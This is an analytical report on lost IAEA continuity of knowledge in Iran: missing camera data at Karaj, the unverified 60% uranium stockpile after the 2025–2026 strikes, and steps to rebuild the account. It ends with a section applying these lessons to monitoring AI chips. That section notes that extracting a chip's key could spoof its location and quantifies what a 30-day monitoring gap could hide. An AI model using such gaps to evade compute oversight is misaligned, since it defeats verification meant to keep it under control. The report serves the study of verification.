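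By that time an attack had damaged one of the workshops, a plant near Karaj, north-west of Tehran, where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel for the explosion, which happened on 23 June 2021. Satellite images showed pieces of the roof missing, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). Iran took down the agency's four cameras and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September.

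Of the four cameras at Karaj, one was wrecked, one was badly damaged, and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three cameras and sealed them without examining them. The wrecked camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the debris. That medium held about a month of pictures if inspectors had changed it at the May servicing, or about four months if they had not reached Karaj since February.

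The IAEA does not leave a device unserviced for more than three months unless the device sends its data to Vienna, and the rest of the equipment passed that limit around 24 August. On 7 September the agency reported that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge at the remaining sites had "significantly further declined".

Grossi returned to Tehran, and on 12 September he and Iran agreed that inspectors could service the equipment. They did so from 20 to 22 September, nearly four weeks late. Iran still kept them out of Karaj and, according to the IAEA, refused them entry when they arrived there on 26 September. Iran held that the agreement did not cover Karaj. In November the IAEA (2021) called this a unilateral interpretation made after the fact.

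That month Grossi said the repeated extensions were "becoming a significant challenge" to restoring continuity of knowledge, according to the IAEA (2021). BNN Bloomberg's *Iranian nuclear work is becoming a mystery to global monitors* quotes him as saying he was "close to the point" at which he could no longer guarantee it.

*Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that production at the Karaj workshop resumed in August and that Iran had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. In late 2021 Iran began enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant with 166 IR-6 machines, one of its advanced models. Asked whether these had come from Karaj, Grossi said that "it would be a logical conclusion". If so, inspectors could see where most of the reported machines had gone, but they did not know whether the reported number was complete.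 According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, the newspaper reported no evidence that Iran was diverting centrifuges from Karaj.

On 15 December Iran agreed to let the agency reinstall cameras. The IAEA (2021) reported that it first had to supply a sample camera for Iranian security and judicial officials to examine in the presence of inspectors. It installed the new cameras by the end of the month. Grossi hoped that they would help to "put the story back together", but they could film only what happened from then on, and Iran kept their recordings as well.

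Production soon moved from Karaj. According to the IAEA, inspectors sealed the machines there on 22 January 2022 and set up cameras in a new workshop at Esfahan two days later. In April they also set up cameras in a third workshop, at Natanz, before production was due to begin there on 13 April (IAEA 2022).

### The removal of June 2022

In early June 2022 the Board of Governors censured Iran over its safeguards obligations, and Iran asked the agency to take out its monitoring equipment. Between 9 and 11 June inspectors removed 27 cameras, an instrument that measured enrichment at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. They stored the equipment and its data in Iran under seal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes Grossi as "gravely concerned".

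By then the agency had already written that, because of the data lost at Karaj, it could not recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. It could still have used the remaining recordings to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with everything else it knew. This is a weaker test, because a false declaration can pass if the evidence against it was in the missing data.

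The agency also said it might still manage the consistency check if it could reinstall the cameras within "three to four weeks" and the stored data stayed under seal. In September, after more than 12 weeks without the cameras, the IAEA wrote that "considerable challenges would remain" even with complete records and good footage. In November it expected any new baseline to have "a degree of uncertainty" that would grow with time.

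### Iran's reasons

Iran presented the monitoring as voluntary and reversible. It had accepted the extra cameras in exchange for sanctions relief, which ended when the United States left the deal. In September 2021 the new head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, admitted that Iran had removed the damaged cameras at Karaj and claimed they were unnecessary because other parties were not honouring the deal (Karimi and Debre, 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras*). Iran's letter of June 2022 described the equipment as going beyond its safeguards agreement.

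Iran was largely right about the law on this point, because a state can leave a voluntary arrangement without breaking its safeguards agreement. But the agency considered one item on the February 2021 list to be binding, a rule on how early Iran must report plans for new nuclear plants.

For Karaj, Iran gave a second reason. It suggested that saboteurs might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack, and refused to let the agency replace them until Iranian investigators had finished, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Grossi called the idea "absurd" and said that nobody could tamper with the cameras. Iran also said that the sabotage had destroyed the missing recordings. An explosion can destroy a storage medium, but Grossi found it strange that no trace of the unit was left.

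An attack had taken place, and a government under attack has good reason to distrust foreign cameras in its workshops. But Iran would also have had reason to refuse them if it was hiding rotors or wanted something to trade in the talks. Its refusal, like Iraq's refusal of inspectors before 2002, is therefore weak evidence of its motive. Whatever the motive, the refusal left the same gap in the agency's records.

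### Why missing equipment is harder to account for than missing uranium

Inspectors can check a stock of uranium by closing its material balance, but they cannot do this for centrifuges, because a tonne of aluminium or steel does not correspond to a fixed number of rotors. Some tubes fail inspection and others break in use. Iran's safeguards agreement also does not require it to account for these metals, which are ordinary industrial products. Rotor workshops release nothing that environmental samples could reveal, and they can be moved, as Iran showed by opening two new ones in the first four months of 2022.

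Centrifuge failures add further uncertainty. In the roughly three months before the February 2021 baseline, Iran took 97 IR-1 centrifuges out of storage to replace failures among the 5,060 enriching uranium at its main plant. At that rate, well over a thousand would fail in four years. If Iran declared 1,500 failures when only 1,000 had occurred, it could hide 500 working machines, and inspectors could detect this only by counting the broken ones.

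The agency can estimate an upper limit for Iran's heavy water stock, but it has no comparable limit for centrifuges. Iran has told the agency that its one declared production plant can make at most 20 tonnes a year, so four years without monitoring could add at most about 80 tonnes to the February 2021 stock of 131 tonnes. Satellite images can lower that limit by showing when the plant is shut, as it was for maintenance in the summer of 2022.

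Uranium ore concentrate falls in between. It is nuclear material that inspectors can weigh, but they also need to know how much the mines and mills have produced. An unrecorded batch would not cause a discrepancy in the enrichment plants' accounts, because it would never have entered them.

### How the range of possible stocks widens

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of unrecorded production, and it ignores breakage. Suppose inspectors have verified a stock of 10,000 centrifuges, counting both complete machines and sets of parts, on the day the record stops. Iran later declares that it made 50 a month, about the rate the press report on Karaj implies. Inspectors think its workshops could have made up to 150 a month.

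| Months without a record | Stock if Iran made none | Stock at the declared 50 a month | Stock at 150 a month | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 10,150 | 150 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 10,300 | 10,900 | 900 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 12,400 | 2,400 |
| 24 | 10,000 | 11,200 | 13,600 | 3,600 |
| 48 | 10,000 | 12,400 | 17,200 | 7,200 |

Karaj went without cameras for about six months. Counting from February 2021, the removal of cameras in June 2022 came after 16 months, and February 2025 after 48. In one month, Iran could have added at most 150 centrifuges, fewer than the 174 in a typical Iranian cascade. That may be roughly why the agency thought it could tolerate a gap of three to four weeks.

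Suppose that inspectors return after 48 months and count 12,400 machines, the number Iran declared. The count proves that Iran made at least 2,400, but it does not lower the upper limit of the range. Another 4,800 machines, enough for 27 cascades, could be elsewhere.

The stored recordings would have helped only partly. If Iran had released usable footage for the first 16 months, 32 months would have remained unrecorded, and the range would have shrunk from 7,200 machines to 4,800. With the six months at Karaj missing, 38 months would have remained and the range would have been 5,700. Cameras that return later can stop the range from growing if they cover every workshop and inspectors can see the footage, but they cannot narrow the existing range.

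Inspectors can also try to lower the assumed maximum of 150. If purchase records showed that Iran had bought enough special steel for only 80 sets of bellows a month, the range after 48 months would fall to 3,840. The result would then depend on whether the purchase records were complete.

### The plan for a new baseline

In its September and November 2022 reports, the agency described what it would do if Iran returned to the deal. It would first check that the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were authentic, complete and accurate, and compare them with Iran's declarations. Iran would have to supply all related records, which would presumably include production logs, purchases of metal and carbon fibre, and lists of failed machines. The agency would then test these records with further measures, including visits under the additional protocol.

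The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) calls sifting through some 1.5 years of video an enormous task. Twenty-seven cameras running for 16 months could have recorded as much as 36 years of footage.

The agency expected to establish a baseline "in time" for its future work, but it could not rule out that activity after June 2022 had been at a very different level from before. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran presented and later check that the number did not change without explanation, but the history since 2021 would still rest largely on Iran's documents. In Iraq, inspectors could compare the tagged machine tools they found with a list from 1998, whereas a February 2021 list of Iranian centrifuges would have been out of date within months because Iran was producing more.

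Grossi visited Tehran again in March 2023, and in May Iran let the agency put cameras back in workshops at Esfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran did not give inspectors access to these recordings either, so the agency had a second set of recordings whose review was postponed, separated from the first by a gap of nearly a year. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore it.

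### What hidden centrifuges could have done

Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at Iran's declared plants. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that inspectors had verified more than 20,000 in 125 working cascades before June 2025. This count does not show how many Iran had built since 2021, because some of the machines may have come from the stores that the agency could no longer monitor.

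The Iran Primer, a guide to Iranian politics, noted in December 2021 that experts were increasingly worried about a "sneakout", in which a state enriches uranium for a bomb at a secret site. The danger from such a site would depend on the uranium available to feed it.

Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU), and an IR-1 centrifuge performs about 0.8 SWU a year. By the standard formula, making a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, or almost seven years in a hidden hall of 1,000 IR-1s. Making the same amount from uranium already enriched to 60%, with tails at 20%, takes only about 60 SWU, or roughly four weeks in the same hall. These figures are for an ideal cascade, and a real one would be slower.

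The second route needs about 49 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency estimated that Iran had 55.6 kg in August 2022, and inspectors regularly checked that stock, so they would probably have noticed if most of it had disappeared. The missing centrifuge record mattered much less while inspectors could make those checks, but they no longer could after the attacks of June 2025.

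## Iran since June 2025: a uranium stockpile nobody can verify

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built, but it still had good knowledge of Iran's uranium stockpile. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, and two days before the bombing began they were at one of the plants that made Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Since the bombing began, Iran has not told the agency where that uranium is, and no inspector has seen it.

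### What the agency knew on 13 June 2025

The IAEA published its last estimate of the stock in September 2025, based on Iran's declarations, the agency's own checks between 17 May and 12 June, and the plants' past operation. It estimated a total of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, with 9,040.5 kg in uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, and 834.4 kg in other forms, such as reactor fuel. The table covers the hexafluoride and gives the weight of the uranium alone. The last two columns assume that each batch had the highest enrichment in its range.

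| Enrichment | Uranium | Change since 17 May 2025 | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | +169.7 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | +515.6 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | −90.4 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | +32.3 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The last row matters most:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

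News agencies usually report that the stockpile is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Enrichment leaves some uranium-235 behind, so each significant quantity takes about 49 kg of the 60% material, and the stockpile would yield about nine.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg, which contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The 60% stock had grown by 32.3 kg in 27 days, or 1.2 kg a day, so the estimated part is about a week's production. The baseline for this material is therefore very good. The agency has not published a similar split for the lower enrichments, and for the 834.4 kg in other forms it carried over its previous figure because it knew of no change.

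Press reports give several totals that look inconsistent but come from the same estimate. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (*Los Angeles Times*) gives 972 pounds (440.9 kg) of uranium enriched to 60%. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) adds 8,599.6 kg of "lower-enriched material", which is all the uranium hexafluoride except the 60% part. This second figure excludes the 834.4 kg in other forms and includes the 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%, although the agency counts uranium at 20% as highly enriched. An older figure of 408.6 kg for the 60% stock is from 17 May.

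All these numbers are as of 13 June 2025, even where a newspaper writes that Iran "maintains" the stockpile. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026), the IAEA wrote that it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

### How access ended

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material at several old sites. The same day Iran told the agency in a letter that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. The bombing began that morning, and the agency cancelled the visit.

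Israel attacked Iran until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. According to Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, the agency's inspectors moved to a UN compound in Tehran. The agency had withdrawn them all by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

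On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded plant. Iran has declared none, so the agency does not know whether the uranium is still where inspectors last saw it.

| Facility | Inspectors' last visit before the strikes | Visits since |
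|---|---|---|
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 | None |
| Natanz main enrichment plant | 27 May 2025 | None |
| Natanz pilot enrichment plant | 11 June 2025 | None |
| Isfahan uranium conversion plant | 21 May 2025 | None |
| Isfahan fuel plate plant | 9 June 2025 | None |
| New Isfahan enrichment plant | Never visited | None |
| Tehran Research Reactor | 18 May 2025 | Autumn 2025 |

Seven of the facilities the agency believes were damaged in the strikes had held nuclear material. Inspectors gradually returned to the thirteen others that escaped damage, starting with the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August 2025. On 9 September, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, in which Iran promised to report on the bombed plants and their material. Later that month, the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force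 after France, Germany and the United Kingdom moved to restore them.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors had visited seven of the thirteen undamaged facilities by mid-November 2025. On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on the uranium stockpile, including its locations, according to the text published by the IAEA. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, but it still let inspectors into more of the undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had visited every one except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material.

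### The second war

The United States and Iran were holding talks in Geneva that month, and Grossi was advising on verification. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued on 27 February, mentions technical discussions planned for the following week in Vienna. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for the second time in nine months.

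The agency used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The heaviest fighting eased in April. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June, but Iran allowed no inspections anywhere in the next reporting period. Inspectors went back to Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, and the agency counted two visits there in the three months to November.

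The Associated Press article in the *Los Angeles Times* describes Bushehr as the only facility that inspectors have visited since June 2025. That is true only since the second war began, because inspectors visited other facilities in the autumn and winter before it.

The second war had little direct effect on the baseline, because inspectors had not verified any of the 60% uranium after the first war. But it ended the routine inspections that had been resuming at undamaged sites, and it gave Iran a second reason to associate inspections with air strikes.

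### The plant whose location is unknown

The new enrichment plant is a separate gap, because inspectors never had a baseline for it. Iran named it the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and offered to let its design papers be examined at the site. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the plant had been "subjected to" attack but did not say whether it had contained uranium. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is and wrote in November that it was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

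Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, though one senior diplomat said nobody knew. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it there. Iran stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% in the same tunnels before the first war. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around an entrance and asked to check the uranium inside. Iran refused, saying the site had been illegally attacked.

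Vehicles could have been removing cylinders or carrying soil to protect the entrance. The institute describes heavy bomb damage to the tunnels, whereas diplomats quoted in a Reuters article on ThePrint thought the complex had largely escaped destruction. The article also reports that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60% uranium was intact. Satellite images cannot confirm this because they don't show cylinders inside a tunnel.

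If the plant exists and has working centrifuges, it would not need many of them, because uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported Grossi saying in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. That is reassuring about Natanz and Fordow, where analysts know which buildings to watch, but it is weaker evidence about a plant whose location they do not know.

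### Why "cannot conclude" does not mean diversion

For November's Board meeting, Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This means that the agency lacks the information to rule out diversion, though the double negative is easy to misread as an accusation. To find that Iran had diverted uranium, the agency would need evidence that some had left peaceful use.

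The opening inventory in the material accounts is the 9,874.9 kg of uranium from June 2025. The agency does not know what Iran has added, removed or lost since then, or how much is there now, so it cannot calculate a discrepancy. Unlike a large unexplained discrepancy, this lack of data is not a reason to suspect diversion.

If Iran instead reported sixteen cylinders of uranium enriched to 60%, inspectors found fourteen, and Iran could not explain the other two, the agency could conclude that Iran had diverted material, even without any evidence of a bomb.

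The wording of Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement adds to the confusion. It allows the Board to act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board first made that finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, and it concerned the old undeclared sites. It did not concern the 440.9 kg of uranium, because inspectors were still checking that material regularly.

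According to the Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, Grossi reported that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the previously declared material it had been unable to verify, including the highly enriched uranium. The agency could not have drawn its broader conclusion for Iran in any case, because Iran does not apply an additional protocol. In 2025 the agency also lost the basis for the narrower conclusion that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

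The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by mid-November 2026 it had gone seventeen months without verifying Iran's stockpile. Even if inspectors now found every kilogram, they would have had no warning if Iran had decided in July 2025 to use some of it.

### Rebuilding the account step by step

The agency has written that it will not be able to restore its knowledge of centrifuge production, but it does not describe the loss of the uranium record as permanent. It says the uranium inventories need to be re-established "based on Iran's reports and Agency verification". Uranium can be weighed, and inspectors have a good baseline to compare it with.

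The first step is a report from Iran. Its safeguards agreement requires a special report "without delay" after any incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and the agency has been asking for one since July 2025. Inspectors would want to know what each bombed plant contained, what Iran moved and where, and what Iran thinks the bombs destroyed. They could check the answers against their own records from late May and early June 2025, which, according to Rauf, include a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. Iran may not know what is under the rubble, so an honest first report could contain many estimates.

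Inspectors then need access to the seven bombed facilities that held material, and to anywhere Iran has since taken uranium. Rauf lists unexploded munitions and the chemical and radiation hazards of dispersed uranium among the obstacles. Leaking uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and poisonous. Engineers would have to clear entrances and make the halls safe before anyone could measure much.

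The third step is to recover and count the containers. For the 60% uranium this is a small job, provided Iran knows where the cylinders are. Operators keep such material in narrow cylinders, about 1 metre long and 12 centimetres across, so that it cannot start a chain reaction. Rauf estimates that 16 could hold the whole stock, each with about 28 kg of uranium, including 16.5 kg of uranium-235. One missing cylinder would hold two-thirds of a significant quantity, and two would hold more than a full significant quantity. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to measure 13 of the 16 for a 95% chance of detecting the theft of two, so they would measure them all.

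Inspectors next weigh and assay each cylinder. They subtract the weight of the empty container to find how much uranium hexafluoride it holds, about 67% of which is uranium by weight. Weighing does not show how much of the uranium is uranium-235, and someone could refill a cylinder with the same weight of 5% material, so inspectors also measure the gamma radiation through the wall and send samples to a laboratory. If a cylinder's tag, weight and enrichment all match the June 2025 records, inspectors also learn a good deal about its history, because enriching the contents further would have changed them.

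Inspectors would still have to check the less enriched uranium at the same time, because Iran could in principle take one cylinder of 60% material and replace it with freshly enriched uranium. Making 28 kg at 60% from the 5% stock, with tails at 2%, would use about 530 kg of that stock. The 60% account would balance, and only the 5% account would show a shortfall, of nearly a tenth.

The fifth step, estimating how much uranium was lost in the bombing, is the hardest. Some of the material was in working centrifuges and pipes when the bombs fell, and some cylinders may have burst. Inspectors could sample dust, rubble and soil to show that uranium of a given enrichment had escaped, but they could not easily determine how much, because it would have spread unevenly through tonnes of concrete and steel, and some may have washed or blown away.

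Suppose inspectors recover 400 kg of the 60% uranium and Iran attributes the missing 40.9 kg to the strikes. The missing material would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. If the samples are consistent with a loss of 10 to 50 kg, they fit Iran's account, but they fit equally well with 20 kg escaping from ruptured pipes and someone taking the other 20.9 kg. No later inspection could settle the matter unless that 20.9 kg was found.

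Finally, inspectors would compare their findings with the baseline. To leave less than one significant quantity unexplained in each stock, they would have to account for about 91% of the uranium enriched to 60% and 75% of the uranium enriched to 5%. The entire stock enriched to 2% is less than one significant quantity. The 8 kg that the agency estimated in June 2025 would add a little uncertainty, but probably far less than the bombing.

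Two doubts could therefore remain permanently. First, the bombs may have dispersed more uranium than inspectors can confirm. Second, if Iran has enriched new material at an unknown plant since June 2025, that uranium was never in the baseline, and accounting for every kilogram of the old stock would not reveal it. Inspectors would need to find the plant, and they lack the records of ore concentrate and centrifuges that would have helped them work out what to look for.

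### How long it might take

Published assessments give more detail on the difficulty of verifying the stockpile than on how long it would take. Rauf writes that the process could take time and would need careful phasing, and he expects doubts about the correctness and completeness of Iran's declarations to persist. He proposes that the agency's safeguards, security and safety staff work with Iran's atomic energy organisation to recover the material, sort it by enrichment and reconstruct the accounts area by area. Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks* (June 2026) reports that former officials expected verifying the stock to be a "heavy slog", with success depending on the scale and degree of access.

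The agency says it is "fully prepared" to resume at short notice, but that does not indicate how long the work would take to finish. By Rauf's count, inspection and data analysis in Iran took more than 1,000 person-days a year before the war, when the plants were in good order and their accountants cooperated.

Earlier cases suggest roughly how long verification in Iran might take. The agency expected to need six or seven months to close the four-year gap in Iraq, where it could enter any building. At Fukushima, re-verifying the fuel in the less damaged buildings took almost four years, with full cooperation from the state and the operator. If Iran presented the sixteen cylinders, inspectors could probably check them within weeks. Checking the collapsed halls could take years, and the agency could not close its account of the 60% uranium while anybody thought that a cylinder's worth might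 be inside one of those halls.

### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

Iran argues that nobody can expect normal safeguards in a country under attack. In February 2026 it wrote to the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The following September its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that granting safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". In November Iran cited repeated public threats by the American president to strike its nuclear facilities again, and reaffirmed that it would resume full implementation of safeguards as soon as conditions allowed.

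At the November meeting, Najafi argued that blaming Iran for the interruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Al-Manar, a Lebanese outlet sympathetic to Iran, reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that China and Russia joined Iran in a statement tying full resumption of verification to an end to the aggression, the removal of all threats, and credible assurances that neither would recur.

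Iran's second concern, described in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* from the Iranian news agency ABNA, is that the United States has access to inspection data and could use it to plan strikes. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering up to $20 million, and possible relocation, to anyone with information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi wrote back that they would make efforts to protect confidential information.

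This concern is well founded, whatever Iran's motives. A complete special report would list where sixteen cylinders of near-weapons-grade uranium are stored, which would be very useful to an air force planning strikes. The concern also explains why Iran could admit inspectors to Bushehr while excluding them from everywhere else, since the reactor's location is publicly known and it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

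But a government that had diverted uranium would also have reason to make this argument, so Iran's refusal, like Iraq's before 2002, is weak evidence either way.

### The agency's answer and the Board's votes

Grossi rejected the legal part of Iran's argument in February 2026. He wrote that the safeguards agreement does not allow a state to suspend it or to make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. He has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation". The EU, in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), and the governments behind the Board's resolutions say that no technical reason now prevents inspectors from returning. That claim and Najafi's "materially impossible" may both be partly right, since a tunnel entrance and a collapsed hall pose different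 problems.

Grossi has proposed starting with "technical and gradual measures" that could lead back to normal safeguards and help create the atmosphere for a wider deal. Earlier requests show what these measures might look like. In July 2025 he asked for the special report first, with discussions of access to follow. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design papers in Tehran, so it could learn something about the plant before anyone visited. Iran might find such steps easier to accept than a full return to normal safeguards, although the most useful one, the special report, would also reveal where the uranium is.

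France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the Board's resolutions. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to restate its finding of non-compliance and demand complete information and access "without delay". By September the four governments had lost patience. They pointed out in a joint speech to the Board (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026) that the agency's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board had repeatedly put this off for more than a year to give the country time, and in their view the delay had not improved Iran's cooperation.

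The resolution passed on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board's own texts show that it made the underlying finding of non-compliance in June 2025, before the strikes. The article instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes.

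The association thinks the Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. Two weeks after the vote, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told an American broadcaster that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, but talks have not produced one. On 12 November President Trump suggested that he did not need a deal with Iran to end the war.

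When the Board met again in the third week of November, Grossi said that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about 18 months earlier of the uranium at the bombed sites, and that it could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Press accounts of the meeting describe rival statements but no new resolution. A few days before the meeting, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out any access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

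## AI chips: what one monitoring gap at a data centre would hide

If inspectors return to Iran's bombed plants, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with their records from June 2025. After a monitoring gap at an AI data centre, inspectors could count the chips but would have no comparable way to measure what the chips had computed.

No international agreement yet limits the use of AI chips and checks compliance in this way, so the evidence comes from proposals, many of which borrow from nuclear safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, takes the IAEA as its model and combines audits of data centres with chips that report their own activity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to check an agreement, and warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test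 many of the technologies.

The proposals regulate compute, the calculation that AI chips perform, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a long computation that gradually adjusts billions of numbers called weights. Several proposals would limit the number of FLOP in a training run, because this number is a rough guide to how dangerous the model could be.

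### What inspectors would monitor

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to find out. In the first, states report their data centres, and inspectors visit them, check a random sample of chips by serial number and install cameras. In the second, each chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a capable state.

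The connections between the chips matter too, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions in text requires far less. An agreement could require the operator to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Cameras and inspections would show whether anybody had changed the cabling.

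To learn what the chips compute, inspectors would compare the operator's declarations with independent measurements. Network taps could record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors could record the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a logging system of this kind, which would supply raw evidence for later checks. Some chips could also sign a log of their own work. Inspectors would then re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

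These designs depend on continuity of knowledge. Scher and Thiergart would locate the chips once and then ensure they "remain monitored". Baker and colleagues want to verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, but the equipment would need guards and access controls to prevent interference. The forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, says the system also needs trusted tracking of chips, but does not cover that part.

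Scher and Thiergart give a practical reason for watching chips all the time, which is that a lost or stolen chip would be hard to find because it looks like any other computer equipment from a distance. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, draws a similar lesson from past arms control and recommends continuous monitoring as the main check on compute, with on-site inspection as the backup. If the monitoring failed, inspectors would have to rely on site visits, which show only the present state of the building.

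### A 30-day gap in numbers

Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100. Inspectors lose their cameras, taps and power sensors for 30 days. Chips never reach their top speed for long, because they often wait for data. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that they achieve. At 40%, the chips could perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2,592,000 s ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

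According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, and training runs commonly reach about 50%. At 90%, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is also proportional to the number of chips, so a data centre with 100,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in the same month.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits that four proposals would set. The table adds two laws and shows how long the 10,000 chips would take to reach each level at 40% utilisation.

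| FLOP | Where the threshold comes from | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Start of monitoring in the strictest proposal | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of an existing model in the strictest proposal | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training runs in the strictest proposal | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in a second proposal, licence in two others, and the EU's AI Act | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law of 2025 | 289 days |
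| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposals | 8 years |

The laws allow training above their thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The month-long gap could hide a model that European law would regulate, but not one that reached California's threshold.
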